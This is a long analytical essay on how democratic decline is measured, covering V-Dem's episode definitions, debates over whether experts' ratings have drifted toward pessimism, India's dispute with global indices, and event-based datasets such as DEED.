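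The five-year limit may matter even more. Edgell and colleagues warn that changing it could greatly alter which episodes the rule finds, since it also helps determine when a democracy has broken down. The test for a gradual reversal seems to matter least, because in the 2020 data it never ended an improvement without a sharp one-year fall as well.

Before 2024, V-Dem's annual reports used a much simpler method, comparing each country's latest score with its score ten years earlier. This would work better on the second invented country because it would show the ten-year loss of 0.09. But it gives no start date, and it can get the current direction wrong. A ten-year comparison shows a decline in Poland, which was less democratic in 2025 than in 2015. But Poland's scores fell only until 2022 and have risen since, so ERT correctly classes it as improving.

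Four of V-Dem's principal investigators still prefer to compare all countries over one fixed period, objecting that the start and end points of episodes are "in many respects arbitrary". They are right about the exact years, as India's case shows, but the choice of ten years is also arbitrary. The fixed comparison is cleaner for counting how many countries are worse off, but researchers need a start date, even an uncertain one, to study what happened just before a decline began.

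An older approach classifies each country as either a democracy or not, and dates only the year in which it stops being one. Maerz and colleagues compared their results with a dataset of this kind by political scientists Carles Boix, Michael Miller and Sebastian Rosato. ERT finds 65 democratic breakdowns between 1900 and 2019, and the other dataset records a breakdown during only 26 of them. It also records breakdowns during 35 episodes in countries that ERT classifies as already autocratic. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which countries were democracies.

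A yes-or-no measure of democracy would miss at least seven years of decline in Turkey. Turkish democracy broke down in 2014 according to V-Dem's data, but the ERT episode begins in 2007. Some scholars trace the intimidation of journalists back to 2002, when the governing party first won power, while many observers became alarmed only in 2013, when the government cracked down on the Gezi Park protests.

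### Breakdown and recovery

Of the 44 countries now in decline, 28 were democracies when the decline began, and 15 of those are now autocracies. Nord and colleagues conclude from this that a democracy that starts to autocratize is more likely to break down than to survive. Yet they also report that about 70 percent of all declines in the present wave, which goes back 25 to 30 years, have been reversed.

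Both figures can be right, because a democracy can break down and recover later. Suppose 100 democracies begin to decline and 55 break down. If 30 of those 55 later recover, along with 40 of the 45 that never broke down, then 70 of the 100 declines have been reversed.

V-Dem calls a reversal a "U-turn" if improvement starts within five years of the end of the decline. Ten U-turns are under way. Brazil, Botswana, Guatemala, Lesotho and Poland turned around before democracy broke down. Bolivia, Mauritius and Zambia lost democracy and regained it, though Zambia has since slipped back. Benin lost it and has not regained it, and Thailand was an autocracy throughout.

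The two figures also cover different groups. The 70 percent includes declines in countries that were already autocracies. The 15 out of 28 covers only ongoing declines in democracies. It excludes democracies that have recovered, which makes breakdown look more common than it is. But V-Dem identified eight of the 13 surviving democracies as declining only this year or last, and some may yet break down.

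Measurement error adds a little more uncertainty. Indonesia and Mexico, two of the 15, are in the grey zone between autocracy and democracy, and so is Moldova, one of the 13. The number of breakdowns could therefore range from 13 to 16.

Completed declines have turned out worse. Maerz and colleagues found 84 declines in democracies between 1900 and 2019 with a known outcome. Democracy broke down in 65 of them (77 percent), and in 51 of those 65, the country then became even less democratic. Of the 19 democracies that survived, 14 recovered before falling below the minimum for a democracy, and five, including India in the 1970s, fell below it only briefly. None stabilized as a weaker democracy, which is what Greece would become if its pause lasted.

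But the 77 percent is a poor forecast for a country like Slovakia or the United Kingdom. It includes the collapse of democracies before the Second World War, and since 1946 more than a third of the declines that ended in breakdown involved at least one coup. It also leaves out every democracy that lost less than 0.10 and then stopped, because those declines don't count as episodes. A country that has just become a near miss should have better odds.

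Democracies seem much more likely to break down when their decline begins soon after a period of democratization. Half of the 28 democracies fit this pattern, and ten of those 14 have broken down, compared with five of the 14 whose decline followed a stable period. These numbers are small, but the gap fits the common view that new democracies are more fragile.

V-Dem records a democratic breakdown only if a country drops out of the democratic categories and then either abolishes multiparty elections, holds a national election under autocratic conditions, or remains an autocracy for five years. This guards against declaring a breakdown because of one bad score. For example, V-Dem classed Zambia as an electoral autocracy again in 2025 but still counted it as a successful U-turn, because it had not yet held an election while in that category.

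The definition of a reversal is looser because it requires an improvement but not a return to the old level. Tunisia qualified for a time because President Kais Saied, who had seized extra powers in 2021, brought back elections. He designed them to legitimise his own rule, and most parties boycotted them. Some of the 70 percent may therefore be cases that few people living there would call recoveries.

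Nord and colleagues report that most U-turns happen around the end of the first electoral cycle after a decline begins, usually within four or five years. Croatia, Cambodia and Togo joined the list eight to twelve years after their first fall. A government or foundation that waited for V-Dem to confirm an episode before supporting a country's courts or newspapers would often miss the best opportunity to help. The watchlist and the near misses are more useful for deciding when to help, even though some of those countries will turn out not to be in decline.

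## Is the measured decline an artefact of pessimistic experts?

Because V-Dem's model assumes that experts' standards stay constant, its world averages would fall if experts everywhere became stricter, even if no government had changed its behaviour. The political scientists Little and Meng argued in 2024 that this probably explains at least part of the measured decline. The journal that published their article also published replies, several by people who produce the ratings, and Little and Meng responded in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*.

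They accept that some democracies, such as Hungary and Venezuela, have backslid, but they doubt that democracy is declining in the world as a whole.

### The argument in four premises

1. The evidence for a global decline comes mainly from expert judgements, such as V-Dem's and Freedom House's.
2. Those judgements can drift over time, and V-Dem's model cannot correct a drift that all coders share.
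3. Leaders attack democracy in order to stay in power, so a worldwide wave of successful attacks should show up in plain facts, above all in how often governments lose elections.
4. The plain facts show no such wave.

They conclude that the evidence is too weak to support scholars' and journalists' confident claims about global decline. They do not claim to have shown that democracy is stable.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Leaders ban opposition parties, take over broadcasters and put loyalists in charge of election commissions because they want to win elections. Anyone can see whether they win, even though they may be able to hide how they do it.

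### What the plain facts show

Little and Meng call an indicator objective if qualified people with the same information would agree on the answer. They collected such indicators from several datasets, mostly for 1980 to 2020:

| Indicator | Trend |
|---|---|
| How often governing parties lose elections | roughly constant since the late 1990s |
| Winners' share of the presidential vote and of legislative seats | lower than in the 1980s |
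| Index of multiparty competition, 0 to 1 | rose from about 0.7 to 0.95 in the 1990s, then stable |
| Constitutional term limits | more common after the Cold War, then stable |
| Attempts to evade term limits, 2000 to 2018 | 60 attempts in 234 cases, 34 of them successful, with no clear trend |
| Journalists in jail for their work | rising since about 2000 |
| Journalists killed for their work | falling since about 2008 |

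The number of jailed journalists was the only indicator that clearly worsened. All 60 attempts to evade term limits took place in authoritarian or hybrid regimes, and they peaked in 2006, before most scholars were paying attention to backsliding.

They also averaged twelve objective indicators into one index, which was close to its all-time high in 2020, while the V-Dem and Freedom House averages had fallen modestly. When they weighted countries by population, their index fell too, from about 2018, but much of that fall came from India and China.

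### Stricter experts or subtler leaders

Little and Meng offer two explanations for the gap and accept that both may be partly true. One is that experts have changed how they score. Mobile phones and social media expose abuses that would once have gone unnoticed, so the same conduct now produces more bad news. The press also writes far more about backsliding than it used to. An expert who keeps reading about backsliding in Hungary may start to see signs of it in the country they score.

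The other explanation is that leaders have switched to subtler methods, which experts notice but simple counts don't capture. Little and Meng find this less convincing, because leaders who had become better at quiet manipulation should be winning more elections, and they aren't.

### What election results leave out

The main replies reject the third premise. Knutsen and colleagues argue that today's autocratizing leaders mostly leave voting alone and instead weaken the press, the courts and civil society. V-Dem's data fit this description. In countries with a clear decline, indicators of vote buying and similar election problems were the least likely to worsen, while those for censorship and the repression of civil society were among the most likely.

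Freedom House reports the same split. Its scores for the electoral process have barely changed since the mid-2000s, and even rose slightly until 2015, while its scores for expression, association and the rule of law fell. The experts and the objective indicators therefore largely agree about elections, but they disagree about everything else, where Little and Meng have few indicators.

Hungary's 2014 election shows what their indicators can miss. The six extra seats that gave Fidesz its two-thirds majority did not decide who won, so an indicator that records only whether the government lost would not register them. The winner's seat share would even suggest an improvement, because it fell from 68 percent in 2010 to 67 percent in 2014.

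Turnover can also stay constant because two changes cancel out. Suppose governments once lost 40 percent of elections under fair rules. Their successors are less popular and would lose 60 percent under the same rules, but they tilt the rules and lose only 40 percent. A third of the governments that voters would have removed then stay in office. Little and Meng acknowledge this possibility but know of no evidence that governments have become worse at their jobs.

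Counts of dead and imprisoned journalists have a similar weakness. The Committee to Protect Journalists recorded 31 killings in Russia before 2010 and six in the years after, when independent media were disappearing. It has recorded two killings in Nicaragua since 1993, but the Nicaraguan government oversaw the closure of 20 independent news outlets in 2021 alone and has also seized newspapers' ink and paper. Freedom House gave the country 0 out of 4 for media freedom in 2022.

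Freedom House adds that its analysts must show evidence that something changed in practice before they lower a score. This helps guard against general pessimism. It helps less with the other part of Little and Meng's worry, because if reporting has improved, analysts will find more events that meet the standard even when governments behave no worse than before.

### Gaps in the objective index

Knutsen and colleagues also found serious gaps in the twelve-indicator index. In 43 percent of country-years, at least a quarter of the indicators are missing. China has data for only four indicators, which record the legal right to vote and the rules for limiting, replacing and dismissing leaders. It therefore scores a perfect 1.00 from 1982 to 2017, including 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square massacre. Turkey's highest score since 1980 is for 1980 itself, when the army staged a coup.

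Little and Meng answer that they never meant the index to rate individual countries, and that many of the gaps come from dictatorships that hold no elections. This is a fair defence against the examples, but gaps can also distort a world average. Knutsen and colleagues found that countries with missing data tended to be the ones declining on the EDI, so leaving them out would make the world look more stable than it was. However, they rely on V-Dem's scores to identify the missing declines, so their argument will not persuade anyone who distrusts those scores.

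### Looking for drift in the ratings

If shared pessimism among experts were lowering all the ratings, scores should fall nearly everywhere. Between 2012 and 2022, the EDI clearly fell in 32 countries, clearly rose in 11, and showed no clear change in more than 100. Annual changes also vary at least as much between countries as they used to. Knutsen and colleagues take this as evidence against a shared bias. It is evidence against a uniform bias, but a bias that came from the news would be uneven, because news about backsliding concentrates on certain countries and subjects, such as press freedom.

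Returning coders can change their old scores, and those who had become more pessimistic might decide that they had once been too generous and lower them. For their second test, Knutsen and colleagues compared the 2019 and 2023 editions and found that coders had revised less than 1.4 percent of their ratings on the EDI's indicators, with no general tendency to lower them.

This test is weaker than it seems. Coders create a false decline when they become stricter in scoring new years but leave their old scores alone, so a lack of revisions doesn't rule one out. If they lowered all the old scores to match, they would be judging every year by the same standard, and there would be no false decline.

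The world average of the EDI peaked in 2012, which is also the last year that the original coders scored in a single round. Since then, coders have added new years in regular updates, so a gradual change in their standards could appear in the data as a trend. The matching dates may well be a coincidence, since Freedom House's average peaked in 2005 and the Polity Project's in 2015, and neither changed its procedure in 2012 as V-Dem did.

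The timing also gives the experts some support. Ten-year declines in the EDI became more common from about 2000, and the surge in academic articles on backsliding came years later. If the articles had caused the low scores, the surge should have come before the declines.

### Predicting expert scores from observable facts

A more direct way to look for drift is to ask what score a country would have received under the old standards. Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, attempted this with a method they call observable-to-subjective score mapping. It has three steps:

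1. They collected 26 facts about each country and year that require little judgement, such as the largest parties' vote and seat shares, the extent of suffrage, and whether power changed hands.
2. They trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the experts' scores from those facts. They used only years before 2000, when few people were talking about backsliding.
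3. They gave the trained model the facts for 2000 to 2022 and compared its predictions with the scores that the experts actually gave.

These are the averages for 167 countries, with both indices on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Year | EDI | Predicted EDI | Freedom House | Predicted Freedom House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 0.518 | 0.518 | 0.586 | 0.607 |
| 2012 | 0.531 | 0.533 | 0.565 | 0.633 |
| 2017 | 0.521 | 0.553 | 0.555 | 0.652 |
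| 2022 | 0.494 | 0.542 | 0.526 | 0.641 |

From 2012 to 2022, the EDI fell by 0.037 while the prediction rose by 0.009, so the observable facts explain none of the decline. From 2017, when the prediction peaked, the EDI fell by 0.027 and the prediction by 0.011, so the facts explain about 40 percent of that decline. Weitzel and colleagues warn against reading much into these differences, since the EDI lies within the predictions' margin of error except in a few of the most recent years. They suggest "stasis, rather than backsliding" as the headline.

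The results changed little when they ended the training period in 2005 or 2010. When they trained the method on earlier periods of democratic progress, it also correctly predicted the downturns of the interwar years and the 1970s.

For Freedom House, the gap is much larger. Since 2005, its average score has fallen by 0.060 while the predicted score has risen by 0.034. Weitzel and colleagues suspect that Freedom House changed how it scores countries. Its 2006 edition reworded several questions, published more detailed scores for the first time, and increased the number of analysts from 14 to 23. A similar gap opened in the early 1990s, around the time that Raymond Gastil, who had been the survey's only coder for many years, left the project. Weitzel and colleagues think Freedom House is probably unreliable for measuring change over time. For Polity, actual and predicted scores were the same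 in 2018, the last year with data.

Two of the four researchers, John Gerring and Daniel Pemstein, also co-wrote V-Dem's main reply to Little and Meng, which makes it more notable that the group found support for "a broad version" of the criticism.

But the method cannot distinguish between experts becoming stricter and leaders becoming subtler, because either would lower expert scores for the same observable facts. The prediction was clearly more favourable than the EDI for countries including Hungary, India and Turkey. These are well-documented cases of leaders who kept holding elections while weakening the institutions around them, which suggests that subtler methods account for part of the gap. But the press also often presents these countries as examples of backsliding, which may have led experts to score them more strictly.

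### Are the keenest experts the gloomiest?

Little and Meng also worry that the people who agree to rate democracies may be those most alarmed about them. In *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues (2024) looked for this bias in surveys by Bright Line Watch, a group most of them belong to, which has monitored American democracy since 2017. The group regularly asks political scientists at American universities to rate US democracy from 0 to 100, and usually gets 500 to 1,000 replies.

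Political scientists who answered many of the surveys were no more pessimistic than those who answered one or two. In October 2022, those who did not use Twitter rated US democracy 65 on average, those who used it but rarely posted about American democracy rated it 68, and those who posted about it every week rated it 66. If following alarming news closely made experts pessimistic, the frequent posters should have given the lowest rating, but the non-users did.

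In mid-2023, the group asked 544 political scientists about V-Dem, using questions it had designed with Little and Meng. V-Dem had invited 60 of them to code, and 44 had done so. On average, the invited experts rated 12 of 13 countries higher than the rest did. Experts willing to code for V-Dem rated all 13 higher than unwilling experts did. Most of these differences were small enough to be due to chance, but they are in the opposite direction from what Little and Meng would expect.

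The experts also rated American democracy about 10 points higher than the general public did, and the gap was largest in 2023. These results make it unlikely that V-Dem attracts unusually gloomy political scientists. We can't tell from them whether the whole profession has become gloomier, because the comparison group comes from the same profession. The surveys also began in 2017, several years after the suspected drift.

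### Little and Meng's answer

Little and Meng note that none of the replies disputes their central finding, that electoral competition has been stable. They welcome the tests for bias but point out that each covers only one kind, and none directly tests for a slow change in everyone's standards. They compare the problem to an unmeasured cause in a statistical study, where a researcher can rule out many alternatives and still miss the one that matters.

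They ask those who want a broader definition of democracy, "If leaders have weakened rights protections, why are they not staying in power longer?" They see two possibilities. Leaders may not be attacking democracy more than before, or they may be attacking it more but losing because voters punish them. In the second case, the attacks would be real but democracies would be resilient, which would also explain how expert scores could fall while turnover stayed the same.

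Knutsen and colleagues argued that the distinction between objective and subjective indicators is exaggerated. They pointed out that two people coding the same election for one of Little and Meng's main sources agree only 83 percent of the time on average. Little and Meng find this puzzling, because V-Dem itself separates factual variables from expert-coded ones and assumes that only the expert-coded ones contain error. Little and Meng are right that the difference is real, even if it is one of degree.

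They also ask for ordinary standards of evidence. They roughly calculate that if V-Dem had wrongly lowered ten countries' scores by a fifth of the scale, the world average would fall by 0.01. Producing the EDI's decline from 2012 to 2022 would take about 37 errors of that size, which is hard to believe. But a small error in every country could lower the average just as much and would be much harder to notice.

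### An experiment on V-Dem's coders

In 2024, Marquardt and colleagues tested whether pessimism about the world makes experts more pessimistic about the country they know best. They invited V-Dem's coders to take a five-minute survey after the annual coding, and 334 of the 1,681 eligible did. The survey asked how democracy had changed over the past decade in the world and in the coder's main country. It also asked whether restaurants in that country had got better or worse, which should be unrelated to global democracy.

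The researchers randomly varied the order of the questions. About half the coders had to think about global democracy before they judged their own country, and the rest judged their own country first. If global pessimism affects local judgements, the first group should be more negative. Each question had five answers, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement):

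| Judgement about the coder's country | Own country first | World first | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.02) |
| Restaurants | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) |

The effect on restaurants was probably not due to chance, but the effect on democracy could easily have been. Marquardt and colleagues conclude that experts can keep their view of the world separate from their judgement of a subject they know well. On this reading, the question about the world made the coders gloomier, but this affected their judgement only where they had no expertise.

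The data don't establish that contrast. The two effects differ by 0.04, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.12, so they may be equal. The true effect on democracy could be zero, but it could also be −0.11, nearly half the distance between two neighbouring answers. The survey was too small to detect a modest effect reliably. The researchers calculated that it had a 34 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 and an 87 percent chance of detecting one of 0.10.

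A larger problem is that question order affects only what people have in mind at that moment. Little and Meng's hypothesis concerns beliefs that coders have formed over years of reading, and those were the same in both groups. Before the survey, 88 percent of the coders already thought that global democracy had declined, and the survey told them nothing new. Meng herself warned the researchers that the treatment might be weak.

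Question order can noticeably affect people's answers. In an experiment with 3,123 people in Germany, Boese-Schlosser, Klatt and colleagues found that it changed how participants described democracy (*How survey design influences people's understanding of democracy*). But a coder who has studied a country for decades probably has firmer views than a member of the public, so a small effect among V-Dem's coders is unsurprising whether or not their standards have drifted.

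Only a fifth of the coders took part, so the volunteers might also have been unusual. Marquardt and colleagues found that the volunteers were no more likely than other coders to work on a declining country and had recorded similar trends in their actual ratings. The only clear difference was that coders without a doctorate were less likely to take part. These findings make a serious distortion less likely, though the volunteers could still differ in ways the researchers did not measure.

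### Do gloomy coders give lower scores?

The researchers also compared coders' opinions in the same survey with the ratings they had given for V-Dem. For each coder, they calculated how much the ratings of the coder's main country changed between 2012 and 2023, as a share of each indicator's full range. They then compared coders of the same country who had different views of world trends.

For the indicators in the Liberal Democracy Index, rating changes were 0.09 more positive among coders with the most optimistic view of the past decade's global trend than among those with the most pessimistic view. The difference was 0.16 when coders were compared by their views about their own country. For eight indicators that the researchers considered especially vulnerable to bias, such as whether an election was free and fair overall, the differences were 0.12 and 0.16. Marquardt and colleagues conclude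 that coders rely more on local knowledge and that global pessimism plays "a minor role at most".

The possible effect of pessimism is small compared with the whole scale but large compared with the decline it might explain. These coders' ratings on the LDI's indicators fell by an average of 0.03. Their average view of the global trend was 0.18, which is 0.32 below the neutral answer of 0.5. Multiplying 0.32 by 0.09 gives about 0.03. If the link were entirely the result of global pessimism lowering the ratings, it could account for the whole average decline in this sample.

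The link probably doesn't arise only because pessimism lowers coders' ratings. Coders who saw their own country decline may have concluded that the world was declining too, in which case the ratings would explain the pessimism. The experiment was meant to establish which causes which, but its result is too imprecise. Pessimism could still explain a fall of a few hundredths in an average, but it is a poor explanation for a fall of a third of the scale in one country.

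### Political bias

Critics have also long asked whether Freedom House rates allies of the United States too generously. A constant bias would not affect an ally's trend, but a government that fell out with Washington might lose its generous rating and show a false decline. This could lower the world average only if many governments fell out with Washington at about the same time.

Freedom House points out that 72 percent of its analysts in 2022 were outside the United States. This makes it less likely that American worries influence their proposed scores, but Freedom House's own staff still take part in the meetings that settle the final ones.

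Knutsen and colleagues cite a study of V-Dem's corruption questions, which found that coders who favoured free markets did not rate free-market economies as less corrupt, and that those most committed to liberal democracy did not favour liberal countries. This is reassuring about ideological bias, but left and right can often agree about corruption, and whether a president has overstepped the law is a more partisan question.

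In the United States, experts' views are closer to Democrats' than to Republicans'. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues compared how experts and voters judged the country on 30 democratic principles, such as whether the courts can limit the executive. The correlation between experts' and Democrats' judgments stayed near 0.80 from 2017 to 2023. The correlation with Republicans' judgments was moderate at first, fell from late 2019, dropped sharply after the 2020 election, and partly recovered after the 2022 midterms. This could be because the experts lean Democratic, as American academics generally do, or because Democrats judged these principles more accurately, and the correlations are consistent with both explanations.

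Partisan coders would produce the pattern in V-Dem's American scores, but so would a president who really did weaken Congress and the press. The LDI recovered after 2020, mostly under a Democratic president, and fell sharply in 2025 under a Republican. The other main ratings showed no such recovery and a much smaller fall, though V-Dem's formulas explain much of the difference in size.

### What objectivity can mean here

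Both sides claim objectivity, but they mean different things by it. Little and Meng want indicators on which any competent observer would agree. Knutsen and colleagues reply with the deliberately silly example of a measure that counts a country as democratic if its name includes the word "democratic". Observers would all agree on the result, but North Korea would count as a democracy. Agreement removes random error, but it doesn't guarantee that the indicator measures democracy.

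In *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science* (2025), the philosopher Sharon Crasnow distinguishes three aspects of objectivity and argues that the notion implicit in Little and Meng's work suits a concept like democracy poorly. She proposes "coherence objectivity" instead. One way to apply the idea is to ask whether the definition of democracy, the indicators and the rule for combining them fit together, and whether the results fit what else is known about the countries.

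China's perfect score fails such a test, although each of the four facts behind it may be correct. V-Dem does much better, because its indicators follow from Dahl's list of guarantees and its scores for Turkey match what specialists have written. But coherence offers little protection against a drift in judgment that experts share. If the specialists who write the histories and the coders who give the scores belong to the same profession and read the same news, the histories and scores could agree and still both be too pessimistic.

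In *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* (2025), the Democratic Erosion Consortium advises users to choose a measure based on the question they want to answer. Expert judgements are more likely to be biased, while objective indicators may miss forms of erosion that are hard to count. Researchers therefore learn the most by using both kinds of measure and investigating the countries where the results differ.

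### What the 2025 data changed

The data in these tests end between 2020 and 2023, so they do not cover the American decline of 2025. The unweighted global average of the LDI fell so slightly that year that chance or a drift in standards could easily explain it.

A slow drift toward pessimism among experts no longer plausibly explains the measured decline in the United States. The indicator for whether Congress would investigate the executive fell by 35 percent of its scale in two years, about twelve times the average decline in Marquardt and colleagues' sample over eleven years. Sudden alarm among American experts could still have exaggerated the fall, and nobody has yet tested for this.

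Little and Meng's indicators would not help settle the matter. The United States has data for seven of the twelve, and six of those are always at their maximum. Its score therefore depends only on whether the governing party lost the last election. The Democrats lost the presidency in 2024, so the United States should score a perfect 1.00 for 2025, the year of its largest fall on V-Dem's index. Little and Meng have warned against using their index for single countries, but the example still shows that their indicators could have detected little of what V-Dem's experts reported for 2025.

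Orbán's defeat in 2026 supports Little and Meng on a different point, that governments accused of backsliding can still lose elections. But it also shows how slowly election results can reveal a problem. Even they considered Hungary a clear case of backsliding, yet its government won three elections in a row before losing. Many popular governments in healthy democracies have done the same.

A direct test for drift would have people judge the same period at different times. In Bright Line Watch's *Wave 29 public survey instrument* (2026), Americans rate US democracy today and then in earlier years, including 2017, on the same scale from 0 to 100. Bright Line Watch also surveyed the public in 2017, so it can compare the two sets of ratings. If people now rate 2017 much lower than people did at the time, their standards may have risen, although they may also have learned something since. Asking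 V-Dem's coders the same questions would come closer to testing Little and Meng's hypothesis than any study so far.

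## How governments react to their scores, and event records as a check

Governments can change their behavior while a project collects its scores, just as experts can change their standards. Governments know that someone is rating them, and they can lose money and prestige if they score low.

### What a score is worth

Some aid depends directly on scores. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American government agency that gives large grants to poorer countries, has used Freedom House's scores for political rights and civil liberties to help decide which countries are eligible. A government near the cut-off could lose a grant if its score fell by a point or two.

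The link to investors is less direct. Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a government is to repay its debts, and a worse rating usually makes borrowing more expensive. Sanyal and Arora (2022), in *Why India Does Poorly on Global Perception Indices*, point out that agencies base the less tangible part of this judgement on the World Bank's governance indicators. The World Bank calculates these six indicators by averaging many outside sources, including Freedom House, the EIU and V-Dem. Sanyal and Arora estimate that the indicators account for roughly 18 to 20 percent of a country's credit rating.

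A single democracy index matters much less than that figure suggests. If the six indicators shared 20 percent equally, each would count for about 3 percent, and V-Dem is only one of the sources behind them. Fitch uses all six, but Moody's uses only government effectiveness, rule of law and control of corruption, leaving out "voice and accountability", the indicator closest to democracy.

The Indian government still took the risk seriously, according to openDemocracy's *Inside India's battle to control the democracy narrative*, which draws on internal documents. In 2020 it set up a committee of senior officials to track India's rankings in 32 global indices. That year Sanyal, then an adviser in the finance ministry, warned in a 36-page presentation that India's low rankings on subjective factors were pulling down its credit rating. In March 2021 the foreign minister publicly dismissed the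 raters as "self-appointed custodians of the world".

### Reforms that barely move the score

The economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman argue that many modern autocrats rule mainly by manipulating information and use open violence sparingly. These autocrats produce few of the events that are easiest to count, such as murders of opponents, party bans and cancelled elections.

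The clearest evidence that a government tailored its reforms to an index comes from the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business ranking, in which India rose from 142nd to 63rd between 2014 and 2019. According to openDemocracy, officials worked out which procedures the World Bank scored and changed them in Delhi and Mumbai, the two cities it assessed. For example, new firms no longer needed a company seal. The changes helped businesses a little, but probably much less than a rise of 79 places suggests.

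A government could do the same with a democracy index that scored written rules. Poland shows how much such an index can miss. The Law and Justice party, which governed from 2015 to 2023, lacked the two-thirds majority that Fidesz had, so it relied on ordinary laws and friendly courts. *Autocratic Legalism and the Measures of Democracy*, a draft article by Rohlfing and Wind (2022), recounts how the party lowered judges' retirement age and filled the Constitutional Tribunal with loyalists. When parliament would not tighten the abortion law, the party's side took the matter to the tribunal, which banned nearly all abortions in October 2020 through what was formally a constitutional review of a law.

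Rohlfing and Wind found that Polity's latest data still classed Poland and Hungary as full democracies. Polity rates how leaders are chosen, what limits them and how people take part in politics, but it does not separately score the press or the rule of law. *Nations in Transit*, Freedom House's survey of post-communist countries, does score the courts and the media, but it averages seven scores, each from 1 to 7, and calls any country above 5 a consolidated democracy. If a country scored 6 on everything and its courts score then fell to 1, its average would still be 5.3. V-Dem was the first of the three to register serious backsliding in both Poland and Hungary.

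None of this shows that Polish leaders had the indices in mind. They had stronger reasons to keep up an appearance of legality, such as the need to satisfy voters and the European Union's courts. But the effect on the scores is the same whether or not a government intends it.

A government has a harder time raising its score on V-Dem's questions about practice with a new law, because it also has to change what the experts believe. That gives it a reason to try to influence them.

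### India's case against the raters

Sanyal and Arora wrote their paper for the Economic Advisory Council to the Prime Minister, which published it with a note that neither the council nor the government endorses its accuracy. The paper responds to a drop in India's Freedom House total from 77 to 66 between the 2018 and 2022 editions. India's scores fell on ten of the 25 questions and rose on none. The largest drop was for freedom of assembly, from 4 to 2.

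Some of their objections are strong. Freedom House noted that Muslims, about 14 percent of India's population, won only 27 of 545 seats in the lower house in 2019. But they had held 22 before, so on this measure their representation rose even as India's score for minorities' political rights fell. Freedom House may have had other grounds for lowering the score, but since it normally changes a score only when something has happened, it should make clear which facts explain the change and which are background.

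They also found that the EIU rated civil liberties in Hong Kong at 8.53 out of 10, well above India's score. That rating seems wrong, because by then Beijing had imposed a national security law on the city, and the authorities had jailed opposition politicians and forced the largest pro-democracy newspaper to close.

The EIU uses opinion polls, mainly the World Values Survey, to answer some of its questions, but India's latest results in that survey dated from 2012. Sanyal and Arora conclude that India's score for later years rested on expert opinion alone. They also object that Freedom House does not disclose its experts' nationalities or fields, though they acknowledge that V-Dem explains more about whom it recruits.

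Other objections are weaker. Freedom House has rated India Partly Free in three periods: the Emergency of 1975–77, when the government jailed opponents and censored the press; 1991–96; and since the 2021 edition. Sanyal and Arora call this arbitrary because India was liberalising its economy in the early 1990s. But those years also brought insurgencies in Punjab and Kashmir and deadly riots after a Hindu crowd destroyed the Babri mosque in 1992. Partly Free is also a broad category, so periods that share the rating can be very different.

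They find it suspicious that India's V-Dem scores fell on subjective measures, such as freedom of expression, while its suffrage score stayed high. This is to be expected, because suffrage changes only when the law does. They also mock a V-Dem measure of referendums on which India and the United States score zero while Belarus and Cuba score higher. The measure does look odd, but V-Dem doesn't use it in the electoral index behind the label India most resents, "electoral autocracy".

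The paper recommends that India ask the World Bank to demand more transparency from the raters, and that independent Indian think tanks build their own indices. The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, reported that the aim was to "break the hegemony of few western institutions". In early 2023, according to openDemocracy, the government gave the job of creating a democracy index to the Observer Research Foundation, a think tank that works closely with it. Dawn's *India plans its own democracy index, after global rankings downgrade* (2024) relays an Al Jazeera report that officials hoped the index would help counter the downgrades. An unnamed official said the index had been peer-reviewed and would appear within weeks, as The Wire also reported.

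Indices from more countries would be welcome, since most established ones come from Europe and the United States, but the government commissioned this one because it disliked the existing results. Outsiders could trust the index more if it published its questions and individual ratings, as V-Dem does.

### Pressure on the people who rate

In July 2021, after months of unanswered emails, Indian diplomats in London met an EIU economist online and offered to supply data and research. They reported that she "politely but firmly declined". The government also asked parliamentary officials to disallow questions about India's ranking, and succeeded in 2021 and 2022.

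V-Dem's experience was harsher. Staffan Lindberg, who directs the V-Dem Institute, told openDemocracy that two well-known Indian professors had asked to leave its advisory board because supporters of the governing party were harassing them, and that one had more or less been forced out of his university. He also said that attacks on V-Dem in Turkey and Hungary came mostly from party supporters, but in India they came openly from officials. This account depends on Lindberg's word, and he is a party to the dispute.

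The case supports V-Dem's decision to keep its coders anonymous, unlike its advisers, who are publicly associated with the project. It also suggests how intimidation could improve a country's score, if frightened local coders dropped out and more lenient foreigners replaced them.

The sociologist Salvatore Babones, a prominent defender of India's record, argues that V-Dem's Indian experts are only giving their impressions and have become "depressed". V-Dem cannot easily rebut this because it has no record of the facts behind their ratings.

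### Recording events one by one

An event dataset supplies such facts. Each entry describes an event and cites a source, so a critic can dispute it without knowing who coded it. The Democratic Erosion Consortium maintains one such dataset, the Democratic Erosion Event Dataset (DEED). A country is eligible for inclusion if its score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index has dropped far enough at some point since 2000.

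The Democratic Erosion Consortium's *Learn About The Democratic Erosion Event Dataset Methodology* describes two steps. Coders first read Freedom House's annual reports and case studies that students in the course have written to a standard template. They then turn these accounts into entries, each with a country, month, year, type, category, description and source. There are four types:

| Type | Meaning | Examples |
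|---|---|---|
| Precursor | often comes before erosion | attacks on the courts' legitimacy, electoral violence, economic shocks |
| Symptom | is itself erosion | less independent courts, media repression, looser term limits |
| Resistance | counteracts erosion under way | a court checking the executive, peaceful protest, fairer elections |
| Destabilizing event | weakens an autocratic regime | infighting among the elite, civil war |

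Most categories also fall under either horizontal accountability, the checks that state institutions place on each other, or vertical accountability, the relationship between citizens and the government.

Coders still need judgement, for example to decide whether an event is a precursor ("delegitimizing or weakening the judiciary") or a symptom ("reduction in judicial independence"). When Hungary enlarged its Constitutional Court, a coder could have chosen either, or accepted the government's explanation and recorded nothing. The dataset shows which choice the coder made and on what evidence. That doesn't settle whether the choice was right, but it means an objection like the one about Muslim members of parliament could lead to a correction of one entry.

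### Why the events don't add up to a score

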